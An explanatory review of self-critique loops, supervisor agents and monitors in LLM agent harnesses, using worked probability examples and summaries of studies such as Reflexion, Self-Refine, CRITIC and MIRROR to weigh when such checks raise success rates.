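# Self-critique, supervisors and monitors in LLM agent systems, and the evidence that they help

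## What are reflection loops, supervisors and monitors?

Reflection loops, supervisors and monitors are parts of an AI system that check its work during a task. The task is done by a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. When an LLM runs as an agent, it repeatedly chooses an action, uses a tool such as a file editor or a web browser, and reads the result. Developers add checks because an agent can take hundreds of these steps without a person reviewing them, and an early mistake can ruin the steps that follow. In a reflection loop, a model writes an assessment of an attempt, and the next attempt begins with that assessment. A supervisor is an agent that watches other agents and can guide, correct or stop them. A monitor observes a run and produces a signal or a score. It may be another model, a small classifier or a simple rule such as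 a limit on the number of steps.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt containing the instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call, and control returns to the user. So in the basic loop, nothing outside the model checks whether the task is complete.

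The software surrounding the model is usually called the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it broadly as the software that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, when validation runs, how the system recovers from failures and when it may stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it more narrowly, leaving all reasoning to the model and barring the harness from second-guessing the model's output. The broad definition better suits systems with checks, since those checks are meant to second-guess the model.

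Apart from its training, the model has only the text in its context window to go on. The window is the maximum amount of text, input and output combined, that the model can handle in one call. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each tool result lengthens the prompt, and a long run can exhaust the window. Even before then, the model can suffer from what *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls "context rot". The more tokens there are in the window, the less accurately the model recalls what is there. Compaction and memory are two remedies, though both leave the agent working from a partial record. Compaction replaces the conversation so far with a summary. Memory often means notes that the agent writes to a file and reads back later.

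*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its job, which is to give the model everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading at every step. On that view, a critique is context like any other. It helps the next step if it is sound, but gives the model misleading text to act on if it is mistaken.

Splitting the work among several agents is another way around the limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) describes a central model that breaks a task into parts, delegates them to worker models and combines the results. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call this arrangement a star, as distinct from chains, in which agents work in sequence, and decentralised meshes. According to Anthropic's context guide, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens on its part and return a summary of 1,000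 to 2,000. A coordinator that reads only these summaries cannot easily check the work behind them.

Teams of agents also fail in ways that single agents don't. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined multi-round discussions that ended in wrong answers and found premature consensus, ignored corrections and unsuccessful recovery, as well as bad reasoning. In an ignored correction, one agent catches the error but the team doesn't fix it.

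### One bug, four designs

Suppose a web shop's checkout rounds prices wrongly, and the owner gives an agent the bug report. The faulty function is in one file, but the code that prints invoices, in a second file, also calls it and relies on the wrong rounding.

Without a check, the agent searches the code, finds the function, edits it and reports that the bug is fixed. The checkout now works, but the invoices don't. This is a false success, meaning the agent claims to have completed the task when the state of the code shows that it hasn't.

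To add self-critique, a developer has the harness ask the same model, before the run ends, what might be wrong with the patch. The model rereads its edit, notices that it mishandles refunds and repairs that. It misses the invoices, because it never opened that file and nothing in its context points there. Revision of this kind, using only the model's own judgment, is intrinsic self-correction. Had the harness first run the shop's tests and pasted in the failures, the model would have had external feedback, and a failing invoice test would have pointed to the problem. (Reflexion, a well-known method, carries such critiques over from a failed attempt to the next one.)

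A supervisor is a second agent with its own context window and, in this example, its own access to the code. It reads the worker's log, searches for other uses of the function, finds the invoice file and sends the worker back to fix it. It could instead undo the edit or give the job to another worker. It could also reject a correct patch and make the worker rewrite code that already worked.

The monitor in the fourth design is a short program that runs the tests after each edit and counts the failures, which here are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. After three edits in a row with no improvement, it restores the best version so far and calls a person. This ends an expensive cycle of useless edits, and nobody mistakes the result for a success. But if no test covers the invoices, the count can reach zero and the monitor will pass a broken patch.

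Real harnesses combine these designs. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent with an optional self-critique phase before each action, a detector for repetitive loops, a cap on iterations and a way to undo each step. Self-critique is optional because it doubles the time the model spends thinking. A run can end when the model replies without a tool call, explicitly signals completion, uses up its allowance for recovering from errors or reaches the iteration cap. Before ending the run, the harness checks the task list for unfinished items.

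### Four questions to ask of any check

Developers use the labels loosely, and two systems with a "supervisor" may have little in common. Four design choices are more informative.

The judge of an agent's work may be the same model in the same conversation, the same model in a new conversation, another model, or a program. In a new conversation, the model doesn't see the worker's justifications, but it keeps any blind spots it has. Another model may share those blind spots or have different ones. A program applies the same test every time but covers only what someone thought to test.

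Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, ranks five kinds of checks. From highest to lowest, they are deterministic tests, rules about the text (such as a format check), slower evidence from the field (such as a customer's response), a model scoring against a rubric, and a human checkpoint, which Macedo counts as supervision rather than automated verification. Macedo also classified fifty loop designs from a public catalogue. Half relied mainly on a deterministic test, a fifth on a rule, 22% on a model judge and one on a person. The catalogue contains designs rather than measured runs, so these counts are evidence of what practitioners prefer but not of what works.

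A judge that reads only the transcript of a run sees largely the worker's own account. The product, here the patch, is better evidence, and the state of the world, such as whether the shop now prints correct invoices, is better still. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic wrote about harnesses that build whole applications, and described giving the evaluator a browser tool so that it could click through the running program as a user would. Applications from earlier harnesses had looked impressive but still had real bugs when used.

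**When does the check run?** Only a check before an action can prevent something irreversible, such as deleting a customer database. A check after each step can catch an error before later work depends on it, but it has to run at every step, and unfinished work is hard to tell from bad work. A check at the end can cover all the work, but by then the agent has already used its budget. Checks between attempts require a task that the agent can restart.

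**What can a judge do?** A judge may comment, rewrite the work, roll it back or stop the run. Some systems have a gate, a rule that keeps or discards work according to the verdict. A wrong verdict does more harm when the judge has more power, because a mistaken rollback destroys good work instead of just wasting some text, as a mistaken comment does. Macedo wants every loop to end in a named state (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted), so that running out of budget never counts as success.

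| Design | Who judges | What it sees | When it acts | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | Nobody | – | – | – |
| Self-critique | Same model, same conversation | Its own transcript and patch | Before the run ends | Comment, rewrite |
| Supervisor | Another agent | The worker's log and the code | During the run | Comment, roll back, reassign |
| Monitor | A program | Test results | After each edit | Roll back, stop |

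### Why long tasks need checks

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes *t* steps with probability *p^t*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the length of task that an agent completes with a chosen success rate *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. Catching even a few errors per thousand steps could therefore help a great deal, depending on how often the check itself is wrong.

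The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant using a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, fewer than half the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

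To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' histories to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, even if the model was large. The exception was Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before answering. Their accuracy held steady even when every answer in the history was wrong. Prompting models without thinking to verify their own answers did not fully fix the problem. Modern reasoning models are thus less prone to making new errors because of past ones, at least on a task as simple as addition. Real tasks offer many more ways to go wrong, but also more chances to recover.

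Exponential decline is not inevitable either. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes completing a task by breaking it into the smallest possible pieces, so that an agent could focus on one step at a time. Fixing a bug in the code of somebody else's shop is harder to divide this way.

Separately, the Anthropic engineer found that models lose coherence on long tasks as the context window fills, and that some start wrapping up early as they near what they take to be its limit. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this tendency was so strong that compaction was not enough, and the harness had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with a handoff file. Opus 4.5, which replaced it in the harness, largely lacked the tendency, so the engineer dropped the resets. A change of model can make checks unnecessary too.

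Other agents never stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective bound and confirmed 68 such failures in 47 projects, under 1% of the total. But a code scan reveals little about agents that repeat steps within their limits. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) sorted the failures in its own agents' runs and found that repeated steps made up 15.7%, not recognising that the task was complete 12.4%, and stopping too early 6.2%. Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2% and wrong verification for 9.1%.

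The same data are evidence against a monitor that stops any agent that repeats itself. With the model Gemini-3-Flash, repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so this monitor would have interrupted a larger share of the successful runs.

Length also makes checking harder for model judges, even though the longest runs need it most. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) had models judge the individual steps of agents' runs. On the longest quarter of runs, the judges' accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, and their accuracy in locating the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

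### How to score a checker

A checker can pass bad work (false acceptance) or reject good work (false rejection). Suppose an agent produces 100 patches, of which 60 are good. A checker passes 54 of the good ones and 10 of the 40 bad ones. Its false rejection rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%, and its false acceptance rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two errors. In this example, a checker that passed every patch would be 60% accurate without catching any bad ones.

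Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict, and someone has to choose the score at which work passes. A stricter threshold lets through less bad work but also rejects more good work. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three good patches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the good patch scores higher in five of the six good–bad pairs, for an AUROC of about 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a checker with a high AUROC can still do harm if its threshold is badly chosen.

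Checking also takes computing time that the agent could have used for more attempts. A fair test therefore needs a compute-matched baseline, which is a system with the same compute budget but no reflection or supervision.

None of these measures establishes in advance how well a model can assess its own work. Recognising a wrong answer is sometimes easier than producing a right one, and a second reading can catch slips such as the refund error in the shop. But a model that misunderstood the bug may repeat the misunderstanding when it reviews its patch, and it may also judge its own work too leniently. If the model has no tests or second agent to check the patch, does its own verdict still help predict whether the patch works?

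## When can a check raise an agent's success rate?

A model's verdict on its own patch is informative if the model is more likely to approve a working patch than a broken one. Whether acting on the verdict raises the success rate also depends on how good the agent already is, which mistakes the checker makes and what happens after a rejection.

### Accepting or rejecting finished work

Suppose an agent's proposals are right with probability *p*, and a gate accepts right ones at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*. An accepted proposal is then right with probability

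*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With invented values of *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, 60 out of 100 proposals are right and 54 of those pass, while 40 are wrong and 12 of those pass. So 54 of the 66 accepted proposals are right, or about 82%. If *a* equals *b*, the two rates cancel and 60% of accepted proposals are right, the same as without the gate.

The gate also threw away six right proposals. An agent with a single attempt per task would therefore deliver 54 working patches instead of 60, though also 12 broken ones instead of 40. The success rate rises only if the agent tries again after a rejection. If it retries until something passes, it delivers a working patch 82% of the time and needs about 1.5 attempts on average. Other invented values give these results:

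| *p* | *a* | *b* | Accepted work that is right | Attempts per acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 82% | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 82% | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 98% | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% | 2.4 |

If a check accepts both correct and incorrect answers half as often, the agent needs twice as many attempts on average, but quality doesn't change. So false rejections mostly increase compute use, while false acceptances limit the quality that retrying can reach.

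Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They had models write short Python programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests on the accepted programs. Weaker models had more false passes, meaning programs that were accepted but failed the larger set. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When each false pass also carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if compute were free. Tasks with no accepted program after several attempts tend to be hard, and a pass on a hard task is more likely to be false.

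### Revising an answer

A critique that leads to a rewrite can damage right answers as well as repair wrong ones. Let *c* be the share of wrong answers that a revision repairs and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. The success rate changes by

(1 − *p*)*c* − *pd*

and revision helps only if (1 − *p*)*c* exceeds *pd*. Imagine a loop with *c* = 0.20 and *d* = 0.06. A model that starts at 40% gains 12 points from repairs and loses 2.4 from spoiled answers, for a net gain of 9.6. A model that starts at 80% gains 4 points and loses 4.8, which leaves it 0.8 points worse off. The same loop can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Break-even is at *c*/(*c* + *d*), here about 77%.

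The more accurate a model already is, the higher a loop's repair rate must be relative to its spoil rate. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that the repair rate must be 3 times the spoil rate for a model that is right 75% of the time, and 19 times for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a loop that spoils more than about 5% of right answers lowers accuracy overall, even if it repairs every wrong one.

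Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often open-weight models repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones when they reconsidered without new information. On grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B also repaired 35% but spoiled only 5%. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points while the larger model's fell by 1.1, because the smaller model started at 17% accuracy and the larger at 89%, which left the smaller one with far more wrong answers to repair. The models did different tasks, so these results don't show the effect of model size.

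Both rates depend on more than the model itself. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its program, and 100 when it also saw material from another model.

More rounds do not necessarily help either. If the two rates stay constant, accuracy converges on the break-even point. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit for repeated attempts at a single question. In the invented loop, further rounds would move both models' accuracy towards 77%, which is an improvement for the weak model and a decline for the strong one.

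A developer can improve the balance between repaired and spoiled answers by revising only those that a checker flags. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives the repair rate in this case as the share of wrong answers flagged times the share of those that the reviser fixes. The spoil rate is the share of right answers flagged times the share of those that the reviser breaks. A checker that finds 80% of errors therefore helps little if the reviser can fix only a tenth of them.

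Another option is to add a gate after the revision, so that the new answer replaces the old one only if the gate accepts it. Suppose the gate accepts 90% of good changes and 30% of bad ones. The strong model in the invented example now gains 3.6 points and loses 1.4, so its small net loss becomes a net gain of about 2.2 points. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives the general condition for agents that revise after reading each other's answers. As the gate's false acceptance rate approaches zero, the break-even point approaches 100%, so even a very accurate agent can gain.

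### Checking every step of a long task

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a task has 50 steps, an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. The agent succeeds with probability 0.98^50, or about 0.36. A check that catches and repairs half the errors raises step accuracy to 99% and the success rate to 0.99^50, or about 0.61.

False alarms can cancel this gain. Suppose the check also flags 5% of the right steps, which is two or three per run, and the agent breaks one in five of those while trying to fix them. Step accuracy drops back to about 98% and success to 0.37. A monitor that ends the run at every false alarm lowers success just as much with a false-alarm rate of only 1% per step. If the agent instead redoes the flagged step correctly, the gain survives and the run takes a few extra steps. The margin is thin because, under the revision formula,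 the repair rate at *p* = 0.98 must be 49 times the spoil rate to break even.

These calculations also assume that steps are independent and errors are fatal. A check helps less if the agent corrects some of its own mistakes, and catching an error early helps more if errors make later errors more likely, as in the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues.

### When the checker shares the worker's errors

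Retrying behind a gate also relies on the attempts being independent. If the worker misunderstands a bug the same way on every try, and the checker shares that misunderstanding, each retry is mainly another chance for the checker to accept a wrong fix.

Shared errors also weaken a second opinion. In the first gate example, one checker passed 54 right and 12 wrong proposals, so 82% of accepted work was right. A second checker with the same acceptance rates but independent errors would pass about 49 of the right proposals and 4 of the wrong ones, raising that share to 93%. But if ten of the twelve wrong proposals passed because of a misunderstanding that both checkers share, the second checker would pass those ten too. Even if it caught the other two, only 83% of accepted work would be right, barely more than with one checker.

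Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this overlap among model judges that had to pick the better of two responses. They built ten judges from five small open-weight models and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors. For *n* judges with average correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

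which here comes to about 3.5. Stronger judges overlapped more. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

A checker from another company may still share the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. But among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, those from different providers overlapped about as much as three Gemini models did with each other. Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with small open-weight judges, but independence is useful only if the checker is also accurate enough. A mixed panel of eleven judges was right 91.5% of the time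 by majority vote, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

These figures compare judges with other judges, and the overlap between a worker and its checker could be larger or smaller. Any such overlap is dangerous because it is hard to see. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that models that share a consistent error leave no contradiction to detect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) divides errors in its model into those that a verifier can detect and those that it can't. Repeated correction drives the detectable errors towards zero, but the undetectable ones remain and set a minimum error rate. Executable tests can reduce that minimum, provided that the model that misread the task did not also write the tests.

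### What a fair test needs

To show that a check helps, an experiment must compare the system with a compute-matched baseline, one that gets at least as much compute. One such baseline is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Another is best-of-*n*, in which a judge or a test picks one of *n* attempts.

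The choice of baseline can change whether a multi-agent system appears to help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies of such systems. In 123 comparisons the system beat a single attempt by one model, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared against repeated sampling. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion may differ in the wider literature. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also had five copies of a small Llama model debate for three rounds, which used about as many tokens as 22 single attempts, more than four times what the number of agents would suggest.

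In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested self-critique by comparing seven methods with majority voting at the same number of generated tokens. The tests used maths problems and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In 36 comparisons, no method did significantly better than voting. Methods did significantly worse in ten comparisons, all of which involved a model judging or rewriting its own work.

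To test judging separately, Mirzaei took eight answers to each question and either had the model pick the best or took the most common. Picking scored 8 to 11 points lower than voting with the smallest model, and 1 to 2 points lower with the 7-billion-parameter model, which is within the noise. These models are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about whether frontier models judge better than they vote. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, and two correct patches rarely match line by line. A better baseline for coding agents is to make several fresh attempts and choose among them with the same tests.

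Some systems beat a baseline with a similar budget. *Dolores*, a structured agent from *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), outscored a majority vote with a similar token budget on all four benchmarks tried. On one of them it scored 0.369, against 0.247 for a vote over ten runs. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that debating agents beat a single agent given a longer thinking budget, though voting did at least as well as debate. Budgets are hard to match. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that the token counts reported by providers were unreliable, so it matched the budgets requested instead of the tokens used.

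**No leaked answers.** *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, criticised experiments that used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. A loop that stops as soon as the answer is right cannot spoil a right answer, so *d* is zero. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that reported gains disappeared when the loop could not use the correct answers.

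A fair comparison gives the first attempt and the revision equally good prompts and tools. Kamoi and colleagues also found studies that gave the first attempt weaker instructions. In some work on removing toxic language, for example, only the revision prompt asked for harmless text. Similarly, if the reviser can search the web, the first attempt should be able to as well, or the experiment may only be measuring the value of web search.

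An agent that succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 69% for its success rate. Running the agent with and without the check on the same tasks narrows the uncertainty about the difference, but even with 150 paired questions, Mirzaei typically couldn't detect differences smaller than five or six points. With only a few dozen long tasks, it is easy to miss a useful gain or mistake luck for one. It also helps to report how many wrong answers the loop fixed and how many right answers it spoiled, since a net change of zero could mean that it changed nothing or that it fixed and spoiled many answers in equal numbers.

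The cost of a check includes the tokens it reads as well as those it generates. A judge that compares eight solutions has to read all eight, and in Mirzaei's experiment the best-of-*n* method read more tokens than it wrote. Rounds of critique also have to run one after another, whereas independent attempts can run in parallel.

Researchers should also report how often the check led to a change in what the agent did. In Mirzaei's runs with the smallest model, Reflexion was meant to retry whenever the model judged its answer wrong. The model judged every answer right, so Reflexion never retried. It compared well with the other methods only because it used little more compute than a single attempt.

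## How does an agent critique and retry its own work?

An agent that retries needs a signal that its last attempt failed and some idea of what to do differently. Without that idea, the next attempt is just another sample from the same model. Reflection loops supply the idea as written text.

### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built the best-known loop of this kind. It has five steps:

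1. An actor, which is a language model with tools, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt, usually as a pass or a fail.
3. After a fail, a language model reads the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try next.
4. The harness saves this reflection in a memory that usually holds only the latest one to three, so that the prompt doesn't outgrow the context window.
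5. The actor starts again with the saved reflections in its prompt.

The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the agent runs out of trials. The model's weights don't change, so whatever the agent learns is in those few notes.

In one example, an agent in a simulated house had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It saw both on desk 1, took the mug, went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial it went straight to desk 1, again took the mug first, and succeeded. The reflection was wrong about the order, which didn't matter, but it also recorded where the lamp was.

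Shinn and colleagues tested the loop on household tasks in a text simulator (ALFWorld), questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles (HotPotQA) and short programming problems (HumanEval, MBPP and LeetCode). In these 2023 results, the agent used GPT-3 for the household tasks and GPT-4 in the other rows.

| Task | What signalled failure | Baseline | Reflexion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | A rule about repetition and length | about 75% | 97% |
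| HotPotQA, 100 questions, with search | Comparison with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python | Tests written by the model | 80% | 91% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems, in Rust | Tests written by the model | 60% | 68% |
| MBPP, Python | Tests written by the model | 80% | 77% |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems | Tests written by the model | 7.5% | 15% |

The ALFWorld simulator reports when a task is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong, so a hand-written rule ended any attempt in which the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same result, or took more than 30 actions. The baseline agent also restarted when the rule fired, but without a reflection, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons. The baseline stopped improving after six or seven trials, while the Reflexion agent went on solving new tasks over 12 trials.

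On HotPotQA, the harness compared each answer with the correct one to decide whether the agent should retry. A deployed agent has no such answer key, and Huang and colleagues found that reported gains disappeared without it. The harness also used the key to decide when the baseline agents should retry, but they never solved a question on a retry that they had got wrong the first time. This suggests the reflections add something beyond a second try, at least when the signal to retry is reliable. In a further test, giving the model a reflection along with the transcript of its last attempt helped 8 points more than giving it the transcript alone.

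For the programming tasks, the model wrote up to six of its own tests and the harness ran them. The baseline was a single attempt, so some of the gains may come from extra attempts alone. The quality of the tests seems to explain why the loop helped on HumanEval and not on MBPP. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Failing the tests was a much less reliable sign that a program was wrong than passing was that it was right. Of the programs that failed, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were correct, and the agent then tried to fix them.

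Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the loop on the 50 Rust problems. With reflections but no tests, accuracy was 52%, compared with 60% for a single attempt. With tests but no written reflections, it stayed at 60%, and with both it reached 68%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the ranking is suggestive at best. The loop did not help in two other experiments. A small open model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four trials without improvement.

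Later tests gave mixed results. *MIRROR* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used Reflexion as a baseline on StableToolBench, a benchmark of requests that require calls to online services. With GPT-4o, Reflexion passed 74.2% of them, against 58.5% for ReAct, a simpler agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested six models on 250 difficult smart-home requests, and five did worse with Reflexion than when they answered in one go. GPT-5-mini fell from 86.2 to 84.7 on a score that penalises both missing and superfluous commands. The sixth model, Grok, gained 1.5 points. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, so they are better evidence that the loop didn't help than that it did harm. The researchers also changed the method, adding reflections after individual actions within one attempt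 instead of between attempts. On 25 tasks about recovering from failures, such as a power cut, three models did better with Reflexion and three did worse.

### Revising without a restart

Reflexion usually starts the task over, whereas *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has a model improve one piece of work in place, without tests or tools. The model writes a draft, gives specific criticism of it in response to a second prompt, and revises it in response to a third. The cycle repeats up to four times, with the earlier drafts and criticism still in the prompt.

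GPT-4's gains varied widely by task. When it had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, its score rose from 15% to 45%. In dialogue, judges preferred the refined reply 74.6% of the time and the original 25.4%. Madaan and colleagues count this as a gain of 49 points, but two equally good replies would each have won 50% of the vote, and measured from there the gain is about 25 points. Their average gain of about 20 points across tasks is therefore overstated. On maths problems, where an error is harder to spot on a second reading than a missing word, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the answers was that everything looked good.

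Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which the loop had failed to improve the work, and found that poor feedback was responsible for most of them. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In only 6% did the model make a bad revision from good feedback. Specific feedback also mattered more for some tasks than others. When rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For making code faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

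*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tries to improve the critique by having the model consult a tool first. To check a factual answer, the model writes search queries, reads the results and then decides what is wrong with the answer. To check a maths program, it runs the code. On 500 ambiguous factual questions, critiquing with search raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 51.8% to 62.0%. Accuracy reached 55.2% when the model made up its own evidence instead of searching.

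Part of CRITIC's gain comes from having a search engine. On HotPotQA, CRITIC raised accuracy from 32.7% to 40.3%, but a ReAct agent that could search from the start got 39.1%. The ReAct agent scored only 52.0% on the ambiguous questions, so the separate check seems to have helped there. The code interpreter made less difference on grade-school maths, where ChatGPT improved from 72.5% to 78.2% with it and to 77.0% without it.

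### Checking before an action

In *Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a web agent prepares alternatives before each action. It splits the task into subtasks and picks an action, then responds to a follow-up prompt by listing what to do instead if that choice is wrong. These alternatives go on a stack. After each action, the model judges whether the result serves the subtask. If it doesn't, the agent returns to the earlier page and takes the next alternative, and it writes a new plan only when the stack is empty. For example, to find the colour of a picture frame bought in November, the agent opens one of three November orders and keeps the other two as alternatives.

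The agent still acts on its first choice, so the method speeds up recovery from mistakes more than it prevents them. Returning to an earlier page also doesn't cancel a purchase.

On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, the GPT-4 agent succeeded on 23.5% of tasks after seven rounds. A tree-search agent succeeded on 22.7%, or six or seven fewer tasks, and an agent that planned and acted without prepared alternatives succeeded on 19.8%. Wang and colleagues also report a 45% reduction in "trials and plan revisions", based on an average of 0.64 plan revisions per task, compared with 1.16 for tree search. However, the new agent took slightly more actions than the tree-search agent within a trial, 6.39 against 6.08 in the first and 7.07 against 6.45 in the last. Wang and colleagues list its heavy use of model calls as a limitation.

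MIRROR adds a check both before and after each action. One agent plans, a second chooses tools and a third writes the answer. Each agent scores its own output before passing it on, and revises it if the score is below a threshold. After the tools run, the system saves failures in a short-term memory for the current step and a long-term memory for the whole task. The agents use both memories when they retry.

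With GPT-4o, MIRROR passed 83.1% of StableToolBench tasks, compared with 79.1% for the next-best system. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, did the grading. Guo and colleagues then switched off each kind of reflection, using GPT-4o mini:

| Reflection | Pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 77.8% |
| After seeing results only | 78.7% |
| Before acting only | 80.5% |
| Both | 85.7% |

MIRROR's two kinds of reflection add 0.9 and 2.7 points separately, but 7.9 together. The version with no reflection was already far ahead of the ReAct agents in the main comparison, which scored 44% to 59% with other models, so the division of labour probably accounts for much of MIRROR's lead. The check on the finished answer, which can send the whole task back to the planner, helped most. Removing it lowered the score by 6.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the check on tool choices and 3.6 for the check on plans. The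 pass rate peaked at five rounds of reflection and fell to 82.3% at seven, while token use rose by a quarter.

TravelPlanner, a benchmark that requires complete trip plans under many constraints, was much harder. With GPT-4o, MIRROR always delivered a plan, while ReAct did so 85.6% of the time. The share of plans that met every common-sense constraint rose from 5.0% with ReAct to 13.9% with MIRROR, and the share that met every hard constraint, such as the budget, rose from 7.8% to 13.3%. MIRROR's checks fixed many local errors, but only 2.2% of plans met both sets of constraints, the same share as with ReAct.

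In robotics, a check before acting can test whether a step is physically possible. A robot holding a carrot can't open the microwave, and a planner that works only from text may miss this. *REMAC* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, a picture of the scene before each step and asked whether the step was possible. If not, the model explained why, and the system replanned and saved the explanation for the next attempt. A second picture after the step showed whether it had worked. If it hadn't, the robot tried again, but the system didn't count this as a planning error, since the gripper can slip even when the plan is fine.

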